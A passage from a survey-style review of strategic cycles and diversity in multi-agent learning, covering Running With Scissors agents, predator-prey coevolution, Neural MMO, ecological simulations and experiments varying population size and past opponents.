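Beattie and colleagues checked that the map preserves the original cycle. They used a slightly larger grid and a 5-by-5 view, and trained new agents against fixed opponents that each mostly collected one item. Over several days of training, the new agents learned to collect paper against rock, scissors against paper, and rock against scissors. This shows that the strategies beat each other in a cycle, but not that agents cycle through them as they learn, because the opponents never changed.

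### Separating the choice from its execution

The map also adds a cause of learning cycles that the ordinary game lacks. Suppose an agent collects rocks skilfully and then loses to an opponent with paper. Standard reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to the loss less likely, including those that made the agent good at collecting rocks. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the agent should change only its decision to play rock. They expect agents to cycle between strategies if they can't separate that decision from the skill of collecting rocks.

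Their own agent, OPRE, has 16 low-level policies, called *options*, and a separate part that chooses among them. Its probability of taking an action is

Σ p(z | own observations) × η(action | own observations, z), summed over the options z

Here η is an option's rule for choosing actions, and p is the weight that the agent gives to that option. Training works as follows:

1. The training program looks at what the opponent saw, which the agent itself can't see during play. From this it computes a second set of weights, q, which groups opponents' situations by how they affect the agent's expected score.
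2. It trains p to match q using only the agent's own observations. The agent thereby learns to infer the opponent's situation.
3. It trains the options as if q had made the choice. When p was far from q, the options change little, so a wrong guess about the opponent doesn't damage a skill that the agent carried out well.

During play the agent uses only p and the options, so it gets no hidden information.

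### Opponents that the agents had never met

To create test opponents, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 14 agents together. Twelve, four for each item type, received a bonus of 10 for every item of their assigned type and a penalty of 5 for any other item. The other two received only the game's own reward.

The researchers then compared four designs. Two were versions of OPRE, one of which also trained its options directly on the results of its actual choices. The third was a standard network with memory, and the fourth was the same network, except that its estimate of future reward could use the hidden information during training.

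All four designs learned to beat the test opponents when they trained directly against them. In self-play, six agents of the same design learned together, paired at random, and the researchers repeated this five times. After self-play training, both standard designs scored barely above zero against the test opponents, while OPRE did best and its variant came second.

Access to hidden information doesn't explain the gap, since one of the standard designs had it too. The standard network still fell well short of OPRE when given the extra task of predicting the opponent's inventory, and so did three other partial versions of the method. Training six policies at once didn't close the gap for the standard designs either, possibly because all six faced nearly the same average opponent, as the fifteen policies that moved together in *Pick Your Battles* did.

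OPRE agents trained through self-play won most of the contests that directly trained OPRE agents could win, but by smaller margins. Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute the smaller margins to caution, because the agents faced much stronger opponents in self-play. Such caution is sensible under the scoring rule, since a player who has picked up only one extra item can't win or lose by more than a quarter of the maximum.

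The researchers also played all 120 self-trained agents against one another and the test opponents, in about 20 million games. The top 16 agents all used one of the two versions of OPRE, but no agent dominated, and most OPRE agents beat some of the others and lost to some. OPRE populations had higher effective diversity than the standard ones, so in this game the better learners had more cycles among them. The standard agents lost to OPRE, so their low diversity was not a result of having solved the game. The tournament used only finished agents, so it can't show whether any of them cycled through strategies during training.

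Some of OPRE's behaviour was clearly scouting. In one recorded game, it crossed the map, looked at the area where the rocks had been, and abruptly changed the weights on its options. It then collected paper and tagged its rock-playing opponent. When the researchers forced an agent to use a single option for whole games, it collected scissors under one option, rock under another and paper under a third. Under several options, it spent much of its time watching the opponent. Some of the 16 options were near duplicates, so the agent had fewer than 16 distinct strategies.

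### From collecting to scouting to deceiving

OPRE combines scouting and countering in one agent. With NeuPL, which stores a population in a single network, researchers can see the order in which such strategies appear. Liu and colleagues ran it on this game using PSRO's usual rule, where each policy trains against the equilibrium of the policies before it. They started from a policy biased towards rock and recalculated the payoff table every 1,000 gradient updates.

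Early in training, the first three policies became specialists, one each in rock, paper and scissors. In the one-round game, the search for new policies would end there, but on the map a player can look before choosing. By 680,000 updates, the fourth policy had learned to observe and exploit its opponent, and it beat mixtures of the three specialists. The equilibrium of the first four policies consisted of the fourth alone, so the fifth trained only against it and learned to deceive it.

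A simplified payoff table helps to show whether scouting breaks the cycle. Suppose that a scout always identifies a specialist and counters it, and that a feinter pretends to collect rock but actually collects scissors. The scout falls for this and collects paper. Counting every win as 1, the row player scores:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scout | Feinter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
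| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Scout** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Feinter** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the feinter, the scout beats everyone and effective diversity is 0. Adding the feinter creates a new cycle, in which the scout beats rock, rock beats the feinter, and the feinter beats the scout. The equilibrium is an equal mixture of these three, and effective diversity returns to 1/3. The rock specialist is useful again because it ignores what its opponent appears to be doing. If there were also feinters who ended up with rock and with paper, the three feinters would beat one another as rock, paper and scissors do, and an equal mixture of them would be an equilibrium.

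Scouting breaks the original cycle, but in this simplified game it leads to another. Real scouts make mistakes and real feints take time, so the actual payoffs are less clear-cut, but the general pattern held in a later experiment. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) trained a population of eight policies on the same game, including an observer and a policy that deceives it. The population contained several strategic cycles and had no dominant policy.

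One could test how much of this variety depends on sight by removing the agents' sight. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) does something similar in a related grid game about matching coins, where one version hides the partner's position to rule out strategies that react to the partner. In Running With Scissors, one would also have to hide which items are missing.

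### More policies and longer training

In the NeuPL experiments, Liu and colleagues compared four runs that differed only in the maximum number of policies. Larger populations were harder to exploit, but raising the maximum above eight made little difference. The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12, even when the maximum was higher. All the runs converged within two days.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the population stops growing at about a dozen strategies because reliable counters become too hard to find, not because the game has no more useful strategies. Another of their experiments supports this. They trained new agents against fixed opponents, each the equilibrium of the first two, four or seven policies from an earlier run. Agents that started from scratch slowly learned to beat the equilibrium of two policies, but failed against those of four and seven even after prolonged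 training. Agents that inherited the trained network's parts for perception and memory succeeded. A population may therefore stop growing because its learner lacks the skill to find counters that exist.

Ordinary PSRO has this problem at every step if each new policy starts from scratch. Liu and colleagues ran it 12 times, with 100,000 or 200,000 updates per policy, and in half of the runs each new policy started from the previous one. Every run found the cycle of three specialists, and most found a policy that reliably beats a mixture of them. Longer training and starting from the previous policy both seemed to produce richer cycles.

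But neither made the populations much harder to exploit, although more training did make them more varied. A NeuPL population of eight exploited the PSRO populations of eight, even when PSRO had used twice as many updates in total. NeuPL both shares skills between policies and keeps training the old ones, so this comparison can't show how much each helped.

### A policy that works out whom it is facing

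A population's equilibrium mixture has a drawback in this game because it draws one policy before the game starts and keeps it whatever happens on the map. As an alternative, Simplex NeuPL also trains NeuPL's network on random mixtures of opponents, so the user can enter any belief about the opponent. Entering equal probabilities produces what Liu and colleagues call the *uninformed* policy, which has to learn about its opponent during the game.

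Training this network took two million updates, or about three days. It was tested against random mixtures of its own eight policies. The uninformed policy clearly outscored the equilibrium mixture, which still had a positive average score and can't lose to any mixture of the eight. Committing to one policy drawn at random with equal probabilities scored even lower.

In a five-card version of Goofspiel, by contrast, the uninformed policy scored about the same as the equilibrium mixture. Every bid in Goofspiel affects the score at once, so a player cannot gather information without affecting the score, whereas in Running With Scissors a player can look around before committing to anything.

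The uninformed policy is trained to do well on average against an equal mixture of eight opponents, so it lacks the equilibrium mixture's guarantee. An opponent that specialises in deceiving it could do better against it than any of those eight.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent against a second population, trained separately from the same starting policy. Both populations had developed the three specialists, but their later policies differed. A small additional network took the agent's memory as input and estimated which of the agent's own eight policies it was facing. Early in each game, these estimates shifted towards the policies that behaved most like the unfamiliar opponent, so the agent was evidently recognising new opponents by their resemblance to old ones. It struggled to identify them in the few long games.

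The uninformed policy did worse against the second population when its training left out random mixtures. Training only on random mixtures was also much worse, probably because too little practice then went into discovering strong strategies.

### Unfamiliar opponents in Melting Pot

The unfamiliar opponents in these tests still came from similar training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a harder test, a collection of games in which agents train among themselves and then meet players they have never seen. It includes a one-contest version of Running With Scissors, a repeated version for two players and an arena for eight. In the repeated version, both players return five steps after each contest with fresh inventories. Trained agents usually meet more than 50 times per episode, so a player can also learn about its opponent from earlier results.

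The repeated version has nine test scenarios. In the simplest, the opponent always collects the same item. In another, a gullible opponent tries to scout and counter, so feinting beats it. A third opponent always plays the move that would have beaten your previous one. If you play rock, it will play paper next, so you can win by following with scissors, then paper, then rock again. The winning policy cycles through the three moves but stays fixed, whereas in a learning cycle the policy itself changes.

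Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, including OPRE, for a billion steps each. Each run of the repeated version trained five policies together. In Running With Scissors, all the algorithms' scores against the test opponents were close to those of random play.

OPRE did much worse here than in 2020. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that newer scenarios may be harder for it and that changes in the computing setup may have hurt it. They also mention that it averages information about several opponents crudely, but that can't explain failure in a two-player game. OPRE did achieve strong results in the repeated scenarios where they trained it directly against the test opponents. A standard algorithm trained the same way was no better than random in five of the nine. So OPRE could learn winning policies for these scenarios, but it didn't find them in a billion steps of self-play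 among five policies.

### Guessing the opponent's strategy in words

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, did much better without any self-play. Their agent uses a language model, GPT-4, to write down hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, such as "always plays rock". Each hypothesis has a value V. After every contest, the agent checks whether the hypothesis predicted the opponent's inventory and updates the value:

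V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one

Once V reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. If V starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single wrong prediction then lowers V from 0.76 to 0.23, so the agent quickly drops a hypothesis when its opponent changes strategy. Ordinary code computes the path to the chosen items.

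The agent beat all the alternatives in each of the nine repeated scenarios, while OPRE scored near zero in all of them. The agent also consistently earned positive reward against the opponent that counters its previous move. Its reward per contest was near zero or negative while it gathered information, and rose sharply once it had a good hypothesis. In the eight-player arena, where the agent has to keep track of seven opponents and choose which to challenge, it did best in six of the eight scenarios.

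The language model had one advantage, because its prompts explained the rules, which the reinforcement-learning agents had to discover. But GPT-4 had not practised the game, and newer language models may well do better. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) has since used similar prompts in ordinary repeated rock-paper-scissors, which has no map, so the model can base its choices only on past moves.

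High scores against these opponents don't show that the agent is hard to exploit. None of them was trained to beat it, and an opponent that knew the agent's method could play rock until the hypothesis passed the threshold and then switch. Something similar happened in one arena scenario, where most opponents played scissors and a minority switched to paper, which beats rock, the obvious counter to scissors. In one episode, the minority exploited the agent so badly that it lowered the average for the whole scenario.

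## Experiments in survival worlds with many agents

Survival worlds, unlike Running With Scissors, have no scoring rule with a strategic cycle built in. Their agents see only their surroundings and have to find food, avoid or fight others, and stay alive, so any cycle has to arise from how their strategies interact. The clearest reports of such cycles come from contests between one predator and one prey, while in worlds with thousands of agents, researchers have mostly measured variety.

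### Robots that rediscover old tricks

In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada put two small wheeled robots, a predator and a prey, in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera. The prey was twice as fast, but could detect another robot only from about a centimetre away. A trial ended when the predator touched the prey, or after about 35 seconds. Each robot was controlled by a neural network, and the networks improved by evolution instead of reinforcement learning. In each generation, the program bred the best fifth of each population, with random changes, and discarded the rest.

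In simulation, populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved for 100 generations, always competing against the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The researchers then tested the best robot from each generation against the best opponents from every generation. Later robots were not reliably better, and some early robots could beat later ones. Both populations kept rediscovering the same kinds of strategy.

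In a run with physical robots, 20 in each population, 25 generations took about 40 hours. By generation 20 the prey waited in place and dodged at the last moment. The predators no longer needed to avoid walls, and they lost the ability. The prey then went back to racing along the walls, and predators that missed them crashed. The old strategy worked again because the predators had forgotten a skill they could in principle have kept.

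With two different roles, the shortest strategic cycle has four steps instead of three. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe one that involves two strategies on each side. If one side is the predators, the winners are:

| | Prey use B | Prey use C |
|---|---|---|
| **Predators use A** | Predators | Prey |
| **Predators use D** | Prey | Predators |

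If predators use A, the prey switch to C. The predators then switch to D, the prey return to B, and the predators return to A.

Simione and Nolfi evolved populations of 80 simulated predator robots and 80 prey robots for 150,000 generations, with five runs per method. In the plain method, each robot faced all 80 current opponents. Robots evolved this way never did significantly better against ancient opponents than against current ones. Endless cycling would produce this result, but so would robots that had stopped improving.

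The alternative method evolves ten robots against ten opponents for 100 generations. It then tests them against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80 of the old and new robots. This removes robots that got better against the ten opponents but worse against the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Having 80 opponents was therefore not enough to produce progress. Opponents from the same generation may be too similar, and the check against opponents outside the training set seems to have mattered more than the number of opponents.

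*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four methods for preventing cycling, with ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps per method. All four made progress overall, but only an updated version of Simione and Nolfi's filter improved in every phase. The other three drew opponents from an archive of past champions, much like the system in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) for evolving competing assembly programs. When all 40 champion predators met all 40 champion prey, the predators evolved with the filter averaged 0.57, and those from the other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.42.

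One of the filtered predators was effective against most prey but failed against one that moved back and forth, which made the predator spin on the spot. The study didn't compare the four methods with a plain baseline, so it can't show how much cycling they prevented.

Short runs don't always cycle. *A Framework for Learning Predator-prey Agents from Simulation to Real World* (2020) reports that in populations of 20 run for 100 generations, later generations tended to do better against early ones, with some instability. Floreano and colleagues saw no such trend in populations of 100 over 100 generations.

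### Neural MMO

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, built a survival world modelled on massively multiplayer online games. Each agent sees the 15 by 15 square of tiles around it. It starts with 32 units each of food and water and loses one of each per step. When either runs out, the agent's health starts to fall. An agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 steps. Agents receive a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive and no other reward.

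Agents compete mainly for food. A forest tile provides five units and then takes 40 steps on average to grow back. An agent therefore needs the food from at least eight forest tiles to live indefinitely, and 128 agents need more than a thousand tiles. Water never runs out, but agents have to go to it.

Agents can also attack one another and steal food and water. Of the three attack styles, one kills at close range, one does moderate damage from slightly farther away, and one does little damage but freezes its target. Suarez and colleagues deliberately made the close-range attack too strong, and they did not test whether the styles beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

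Researchers trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 policies. Each policy controlled up to 16 agents, so the worlds held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents. Average lifetimes in these worlds aren't comparable, because a crowded world is harder to survive in. The researchers therefore put two trained populations into the same world, where agents from the larger population always lived longer.

These results rank the four populations by size, with no strategic cycle among them, since a cycle would require a smaller population to beat a larger one at least once. They don't rule out cycles among the policies within a population, or among checkpoints from different stages of training. The tests also can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more policies, because both numbers rose together.

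To separate the two, Suarez and colleagues trained agents on a single fixed map and changed one number at a time. With more agents, the population explored more of the map, probably because nearby food ran out sooner and agents had to look farther. The effect was much weaker when the maps varied, since populations of every size then explored adequately. Larger populations still won the merged tests, so better exploration is probably not the only reason for their success. The researchers suggest that agents from small populations learn brittle policies that fail under stronger competition.

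By contrast, adding policies spread agents across the map. Agents with a single policy tended to follow one deep path into it, while those with eight policies spread into largely separate territories. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) also shows a map with 32 policies, by which point the population had run out of new ways to explore. Those experiments used the earlier version of the world, so they are not an independent confirmation.

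The proposed explanation is that agents with the same policy can't gain a lasting advantage over one another, because whatever one learns, the others learn too. They do better as a group if they find an area with enough food for all of them, away from agents that follow other policies. Agents can see whether a neighbour shares their policy, so they can learn to treat agents with other policies differently.

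Agents that share a policy still have an incentive to compete, because each agent's reward counts only its own survival. An agent that takes food from a copy of itself earns more reward, and training reinforces that behavior, even though sharing a policy removes any lasting advantage over the copy. Ordinary self-play depends on the same effect when a policy learns to beat its own copy.

A payoff table can fail to show differences in territory. If eight policies lived in eight equally good areas, they would rarely meet and would survive for about the same time. Every entry in their payoff table would be close to zero, and so would their effective diversity, even though anyone looking at the map could tell them apart.

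### Evolution without a reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents that receive no reward. An agent that collects enough resources can produce a child, whose neural network is a slightly altered copy of its parent's. Agents that fail to find food or water die. Behaviour changes only because some agents leave more descendants than others. Each agent has its own network, so the number of policies grows with the number of agents, whereas up to 16 agents shared a policy in Neural MMO.

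One set of experiments simulated a beach. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass to survive, and they also need biomass to reproduce. Some wander inland, can't find their way back to the water and die, leaving their biomass on land. As biomass builds up on land, the population in the water shrinks. An agent that could walk inland, eat and return would have a large supply to itself. The researchers call this behaviour mining, and counted it as present once the loose biomass on land had fallen at least 10% from its peak.

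Agents with a built-in compass often evolved it. Each run lasted two million steps unless the population died out first:

| World size | Starting agents | Runs with mining | Runs that ended in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

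Mining appeared even in the smallest worlds, so larger scale mostly made it more reliable. In two cases, mining came closer to appearing only at large scale. Agents without a compass mined only in the largest world in this experiment, in one of four runs, although a later test found one case in a 256 × 256 world that started with 8,192 agents. Populations with very small networks died out in every 256 × 256 run but consistently mined in 512 × 512 worlds.

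The number of agents at the start made no significant difference on a map of fixed size. Whether a 256 × 256 world began with 128 agents or 8,192, the population moved towards a similar size within 50,000 steps, because resources limited how many agents could survive. In a world where agents reproduce, the starting population is therefore a poor measure of how many policies undergo selection. Adding resources, however, made mining more common.

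Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side. They compared 4 worlds of 512 × 512, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128, so each set had the same total area and number of starting agents. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but did not appear reliably in the small ones. They conclude that a world's size changes its dynamics, rather than only averaging out chance.

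The comparison shows that a large world does not behave like the average of its parts, but it may still behave like the luckiest of them. One 512 × 512 world has the area of sixteen 128 × 128 worlds. If agents discovered mining in only a quarter of small worlds, a group of sixteen would contain at least one discovery 99% of the time. In a large world, the discoverers' descendants can then spread everywhere and resettle areas where others have died out, whereas agents in separate small worlds cannot reach one another.

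Another experiment tested the effect of sight in an ocean world. In 512 × 512 worlds, agents that saw a patch of 7 by 7 squares reached an average population of about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for agents that couldn't see. The sighted agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often, but they killed about three victims for every four attacks. A 3-by-3 view was hardly better than none, and a 9-by-9 view was no better than 7 by 7.

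In one of the largest worlds, agents cleared the beach, biomass built up again at its ends, and some groups developed mining a second time. The changing food supply is enough to explain this return to mining, although it resembles a learning cycle. Nothing suggests that a third strategy had beaten the miners and then lost to the strategy that preceded mining.

### Numbers that cycle while strategies need not

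In many natural ecosystems, the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in turn. The standard description is the Lotka-Volterra model:

growth rate of prey = α − β × (number of predators)

growth rate of predators = δ × (number of prey) − γ

Here α is the prey's birth rate, γ is the predators' death rate, and β and δ describe how hunting affects each side. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and eat them faster than they can breed. The predators then run short of food and decline, and the prey recover. The predators' numbers lag a quarter of a cycle behind the prey's.

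Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) found this pattern among learning agents in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. Predators had limited sight, starved if they didn't eat, and could hunt in groups, which made a catch more likely but meant sharing it. Both populations began to rise and fall much as in the model. With the constants the researchers fitted to one run, the model's balance point is about 17,900 predators and 1,600 prey, and a small cycle around it takes about 2,400 steps.

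These cycles are easy to confuse with those in rock-paper-scissors, because both the Lotka-Volterra model and the replicator dynamic produce closed loops. In rock-paper-scissors, the share of the population using each strategy rises and falls. In the Lotka-Volterra model, the number of animals rises and falls, while the four constants that represent their abilities stay fixed. Floreano and colleagues point out that such models take the abilities of both species as given. Wolves can become more and less common without changing how they hunt, and two players of rock-paper-scissors can keep cycling through strategies while their number stays at two.

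Only the predators learned in this experiment. The prey could not develop new ways of escaping in response to new ways of hunting, so the two sides could not cycle through strategies as the robots did. The predators shared one network, which received a short identity code for each agent so that individuals could behave differently.

Yang and colleagues argue that learning is essential to the population cycles. They moved trained predators into a world where prey bred faster, and the cycles returned as long as learning stayed on. With learning switched off, the prey multiplied until they filled the map, and the predators, unable to form groups, starved. But this shows only that a fixed policy from one world failed in another. The Lotka-Volterra model cycles without learning. A fairer test would switch learning off in the world where the predators had trained.

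The study's largest run, with two million predators, kept their number constant and examined group hunting instead. The researchers alternately supplied rabbits, which one predator can catch alone, and sheep, which require a group. The share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when rabbits arrived and rose sharply when sheep did. The predators may have relearned group hunting each time, or a single policy may have reacted to the prey in view. Freezing the policy and repeating the food changes would show which happened.

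### How to test for a strategic cycle

None of these three many-agent studies published a payoff table of individual policies or named a strategic cycle, so their evidence concerns variety more than cycles. To look for a cycle, one would need a separate experiment after training:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training, then switch off learning and mutation.
2. Put equal numbers of agents from two checkpoints in the same world, and replace any that die with agents of the same kind. Compare average lifetimes over many maps, and repeat for every pair.
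3. Look for a ring in which A outlives B, B outlives C, and C outlives A.
4. Repeat the test with several checkpoints in the world at once, and in different proportions.

Replacing agents that die keeps population sizes constant, so researchers can't mistake a rise and fall in population for a change in strategy. With predators and prey, which have different roles, they would look for a four-step cycle like the one in the earlier table.

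Chance can also create rings, so anyone who finds one should play it again in new worlds.

The fourth step is necessary because which policy does better can depend on how common each one is. Take a version of Hawk-Dove in which two doves get 1 point each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove and leaves it nothing, and two hawks lose 1 each. When a tenth of the population are hawks, hawks average 1.7 points and doves 0.9. When nine tenths are hawks, hawks average −0.7 and doves 0.1. So a ring found with equal numbers of each policy might disappear or change direction in another mixture.

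Counting wins isn't enough to find a cycle. In an example from *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), one strategy defeats 499 of 500 opponents and another defeats 498, but the second beats the first. The paper instead uses a *dominance tournament*, in which a new champion joins a list only if it beats every champion already on it. This identifies real progress, but the list can't contain a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, the list would stop after rock and paper, because scissors loses to rock.

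*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends *α-rank*, which treats checkpoints as competing types in a small imaginary population. It calculates how often a newcomer of one type would take over from another, and how much time the population would spend with each type in the long run. Under the paper's interpretation, the run's history is a ladder if one checkpoint accounts for nearly all of that time, and contains a cycle if several share it. Like effective diversity, though, α-rank can miss a cycle among weaker agents if one agent beats them all.

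## Experiments that vary population size, past opponents and training length

The Neural MMO tests couldn't separate the effect of more policies from that of more agents. Other experiments change only the number of policies that train together, the number of past opponents a learner faces, or the length of training. Some measure how strong the agents became, some how varied they were, and some how often they formed strategic cycles, and any of these can change without the others.

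### From one policy to sixteen

McKee and colleagues trained each population on a single map and used the same set of maps for every population size. In capture the flag, with two players on each team, larger populations were stronger:

| Policies | Elo rating | Expected score against the next smaller population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 751 | – |
| 2 | 936 | 74% |
| 4 | 1,042 | 65% |
| 8 | 1,123 | 61% |
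| 16 | 1,145 | 53% |

Adding a second policy brought the largest gain, and going from eight policies to sixteen brought very little. The researchers drew players at random from each population instead of picking the best, so the large populations didn't win just by having more chances to produce one lucky agent. However, the Elo ratings measure only strength, giving each population a single number that can't represent a cycle.

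Larger populations also did better in the cooking game Overcooked, where both players receive the same reward. This is probably because a cook that trains only with copies of itself learns habits that other partners don't share. Strategic cycles can't explain the gain, because any change that helps one cook raises the shared score, so a series of improvements can never return to its starting point.

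In the other two games, population size had no significant effect on reward. In one, players harvest apples from patches that stop growing once emptied, and in the other they cross a crowded map without colliding. Each population size had only five runs in these games, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Behaviour became more varied in all four games, including the two where reward didn't change. McKee and colleagues measured variety as the probability that two policies drawn from the population would choose different actions in the same situation. If the same policy can be drawn twice, part of the increase is automatic, because a repeat draw happens half the time with two policies but only an eighth of the time with eight. Different actions can also lead to the same result, as when two players walk around opposite sides of a wall.

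Varied maps helped at least as much as varied opponents. In a separate capture-the-flag experiment, McKee and colleagues trained single policies on different numbers of maps and tested them on one map they had all trained on. Policies trained only on that map were rated 604, while those trained on a hundred maps were rated 1,245. This 641-point gap is larger than the 394-point gap between populations of one and sixteen policies. A large population may therefore partly make up for the lack of variety in a single map, as the exploration results from Neural MMO also suggested.

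### Language models that set one another problems

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) varied population size in a contest between copies of a language model. Some copies, the teachers, write short Python problems, and others, the students, try to solve them. A teacher's reward for a valid problem is 1 minus the share of the student's attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the student solves only rarely. Each teacher or student is an *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared model whose own weights stay fixed.

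For comparison, the researchers trained a single adapter to both write and solve problems. It soon solved almost everything it wrote, because its problems became easier. By step 100, the problems included a function that multiplied a number by three.

With separate teachers and students, the students' average success rate rose and fell throughout training. The swings were mild with one teacher and one student, clear with four of each, and larger with eight. Independent swings would partly cancel out in an average over several students, so the students' success rates probably rose and fell together, much as the fifteen policies in *Pick Your Battles* changed strategy together.

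A swinging success rate could come from a learning cycle, or from teachers and students taking turns pulling ahead while both keep improving. Other measurements support the second explanation, since the teachers' programs grew more complex and more varied throughout training. A direct test would be to give late students problems from early teachers, and early students problems from late teachers.

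The larger swings did not bring higher scores. These are averages over ten tests of coding and mathematics:

| Population | Updates per adapter | Updates in total | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 200 | 200 | 42.3 |
| 1 teacher, 1 student | 200 | 400 | 45.4 |
| 4 teachers, 4 students | 200 | 1,600 | 45.5 |
| 8 teachers, 8 students | 100 | 1,600 | 42.5 |

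Separating the two roles accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the single adapter. The effect of adding more adapters depended on the test. Going from one student to four raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, from 17.3 to 27.4, but lowered it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.5 to 84.6. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population of four and four beat the single adapter on every test, but in their detailed results it scored lower on two of the ten. The error ranges for the populations reflect differences between adapters, not between repeated training runs, so small gaps may be due to chance.

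### Practice per policy and practice in total

In capture the flag, every policy trained for 3 billion steps, so a population of one used 3 billion steps in total and a population of sixteen used 48 billion. This fairly tests whether a policy learns more from the same amount of practice when its opponents are more varied. But it doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of steps among policies, because one policy trained for 48 billion steps might have done as well as sixteen trained for 3 billion each.

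McKee and colleagues trained until rewards levelled off. In self-play, this is weak evidence that the single policy had little left to gain, because a policy that keeps cycling also averages zero against its own copy.

In the language-model experiment, two populations happened to use the same total of 1,600 updates, one with eight adapters trained for 200 updates each and the other with sixteen trained for 100 each. Students in the smaller population scored three points higher. One teacher and one student, using a quarter as many updates in total, did about as well as the eight adapters. If updates are limited, these results favor training fewer adapters for longer.

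The argument is weaker if time is the main constraint, because the adapters share most of the underlying model's computation. On the same machine, 200 steps take about 61 hours with one adapter, 80 with eight and 110 with sixteen.

### One past opponent or ten

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past opponents and counted the resulting cycles. The experiments used Core War, a game in which programs share one simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the programs. Each round searched for a program that did well against the champions of the previous K rounds, and the winner became the next champion. The researchers ran this process from 96 human-written starting programs.

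With K = 1, the method is naive self-play. Increasing K to 10, which covered the full history, reduced three-cycles among the champions by 77%. This fits the theorems on population size, in which a learner that must beat more opponents has fewer ways to cycle.

The 77% drop is a total across all runs, so a few runs with many cycles could account for much of it. Increasing K also changed the type of contest. With one past opponent, a new program fights a duel, but with ten it shares the memory with all of them at once. Surviving against ten opponents at once may require different tactics from winning a duel, and Kumar and colleagues counted cycles in duels. They could have separated the effect of more opponents from the effect of the contest type by having each new program fight ten duels and averaging the results.

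Champions improved against human-written programs even when they formed many cycles among themselves. The researchers measured the share of 317 such programs that each champion beat or tied, and on average this share rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1. This is possible because payoffs have a skill component as well as a cyclic one.

Opponents that never change seem to produce much narrower programs. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Of those programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but the average specialist beat or tied only 28% of them.

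### Old opponents on a small budget

Facing past opponents can also slow learning down. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared three sets of training opponents in a card game where four players race to get rid of their cards. Each training run lasted 320,000 games, which took at most 13 hours on a laptop. These are the win rates against three copies of the strongest rule-based player, where 25% would be an equal share:

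| Training opponents | Policy gradient | Learning the value of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Mixture of current policy and checkpoints | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| The rule-based player itself | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Training against the current policy worked best, even better than training against the test opponent. Patwa suggests that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already exploit, so it learns little from playing them.

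Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games. For policy gradient, the 2.9-point gap between the current policy and the mixture is only about 1.3 times the standard error from the test games, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

The amount of training data also differed. When the current policy plays all four seats, the program learns from every player's decisions. When checkpoints fill some of the seats, it doesn't learn from their decisions, so the same number of games can provide as little as a quarter of the data. Patwa doesn't discuss this difference, which could explain the result even if old opponents are as useful as current ones. A fairer comparison would give each learner the same number of decisions to learn from.

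Even if the result holds up, it doesn't conflict with the one from Core War. In the game where the higher number wins, an agent that has reached 50 learns nothing from playing against 10 again. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing scissors will go back to rock unless it also plays against an old paper policy. Playing old opponents therefore helps prevent cycles, though it wastes training time when the goal is general skill.

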